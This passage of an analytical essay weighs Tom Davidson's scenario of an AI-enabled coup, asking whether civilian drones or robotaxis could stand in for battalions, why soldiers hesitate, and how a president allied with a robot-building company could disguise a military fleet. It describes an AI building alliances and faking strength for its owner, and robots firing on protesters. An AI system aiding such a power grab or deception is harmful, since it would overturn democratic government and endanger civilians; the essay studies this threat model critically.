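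Davidson gave no calculation for his figure. A battalion usually has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so three battalions have 1,500 to 3,000, and his drones would outnumber them by between three and seven to one. The figure is not absurd, but a drone cannot do most of what a soldier does in a coup, such as taking a minister into custody or sitting at the desk in a television studio. Davidson was also describing military drones built with the help of an AI far more capable than present systems.

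Civilian drones would be a much poorer fit. They have no weapons, so they could intimidate people only by bluffing. An official who saw 20 drones outside the window might not know whether they carried anything dangerous, and might do as he was told for an hour. The bluff would fail once somebody brought one down and found a parcel. No company appears to have enough machines in one city either. Zipline's network around Dallas may have up to 500 docks, a twentieth of Davidson's number, and Waymo's whole fleet in the summer of 2026 was nearly 4,000 cars across 15 metropolitan areas (Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*).

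The part of Davidson's argument that still applies is that an AI that could build alliances and create a false impression of strength would be useful to its owner. This has little to do with drones, because the owner could have any kind of fleet, or none.

Past coups also give an owner little reason to expect success. Davidson counts about 400 coup attempts in the second half of the twentieth century, of which more than 200 succeeded, but says they mostly took place outside mature democracies. He expects that a coup in the United States today would cause an uproar and bring the country to a standstill, because people would not accept the new government. The robots in his scenario overcome this resistance by firing on protesters and replacing striking workers, neither of which parcel drones or taxis could do.

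### Whether soldiers would hesitate

The sceptic can add that the few battalions succeeded for reasons a company could not reproduce. They had weapons and often allies among the generals or ministers. Above all, their opponents hesitated, because soldiers are reluctant to shoot at people in the same uniform. Davidson notes that armies are also very reluctant to fire on civilians. That reluctance helped to defeat a coup in Moscow in August 1991, when troops would not storm a parliament building that unarmed crowds were protecting.

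A company's robots would mostly not benefit from the hesitation that let a few battalions take over a country, because a soldier who destroys a driverless taxi kills nobody and betrays no comrade. Soldiers would hesitate again if the cars carried passengers or had a friendly crowd around them, but only to avoid harming the people.

This reply is very strong against an owner who acts alone, but weaker against one who has an ally in the government. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that a president who could not persuade the army to support a coup might join forces with a company that was building an army of its own. Davidson agreed, and added that the president and the company could describe the machines as general-purpose robots and deny any military threat. Even officers with no qualms about destroying robots would then hesitate, because their commander-in-chief had ordered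 them to leave the company's property alone.

In that situation, blocking roads and watching barracks could become useful, because the president would provide the authority that the fleet lacked. During the Turkish coup attempt, local authorities loyal to Erdoğan parked lorries and rubbish trucks across the gates of some barracks to keep tanks inside. A loaded lorry can weigh ten times as much as a robotaxi, though, and a tank crew that had decided which side to obey could push through a row of taxis within minutes.
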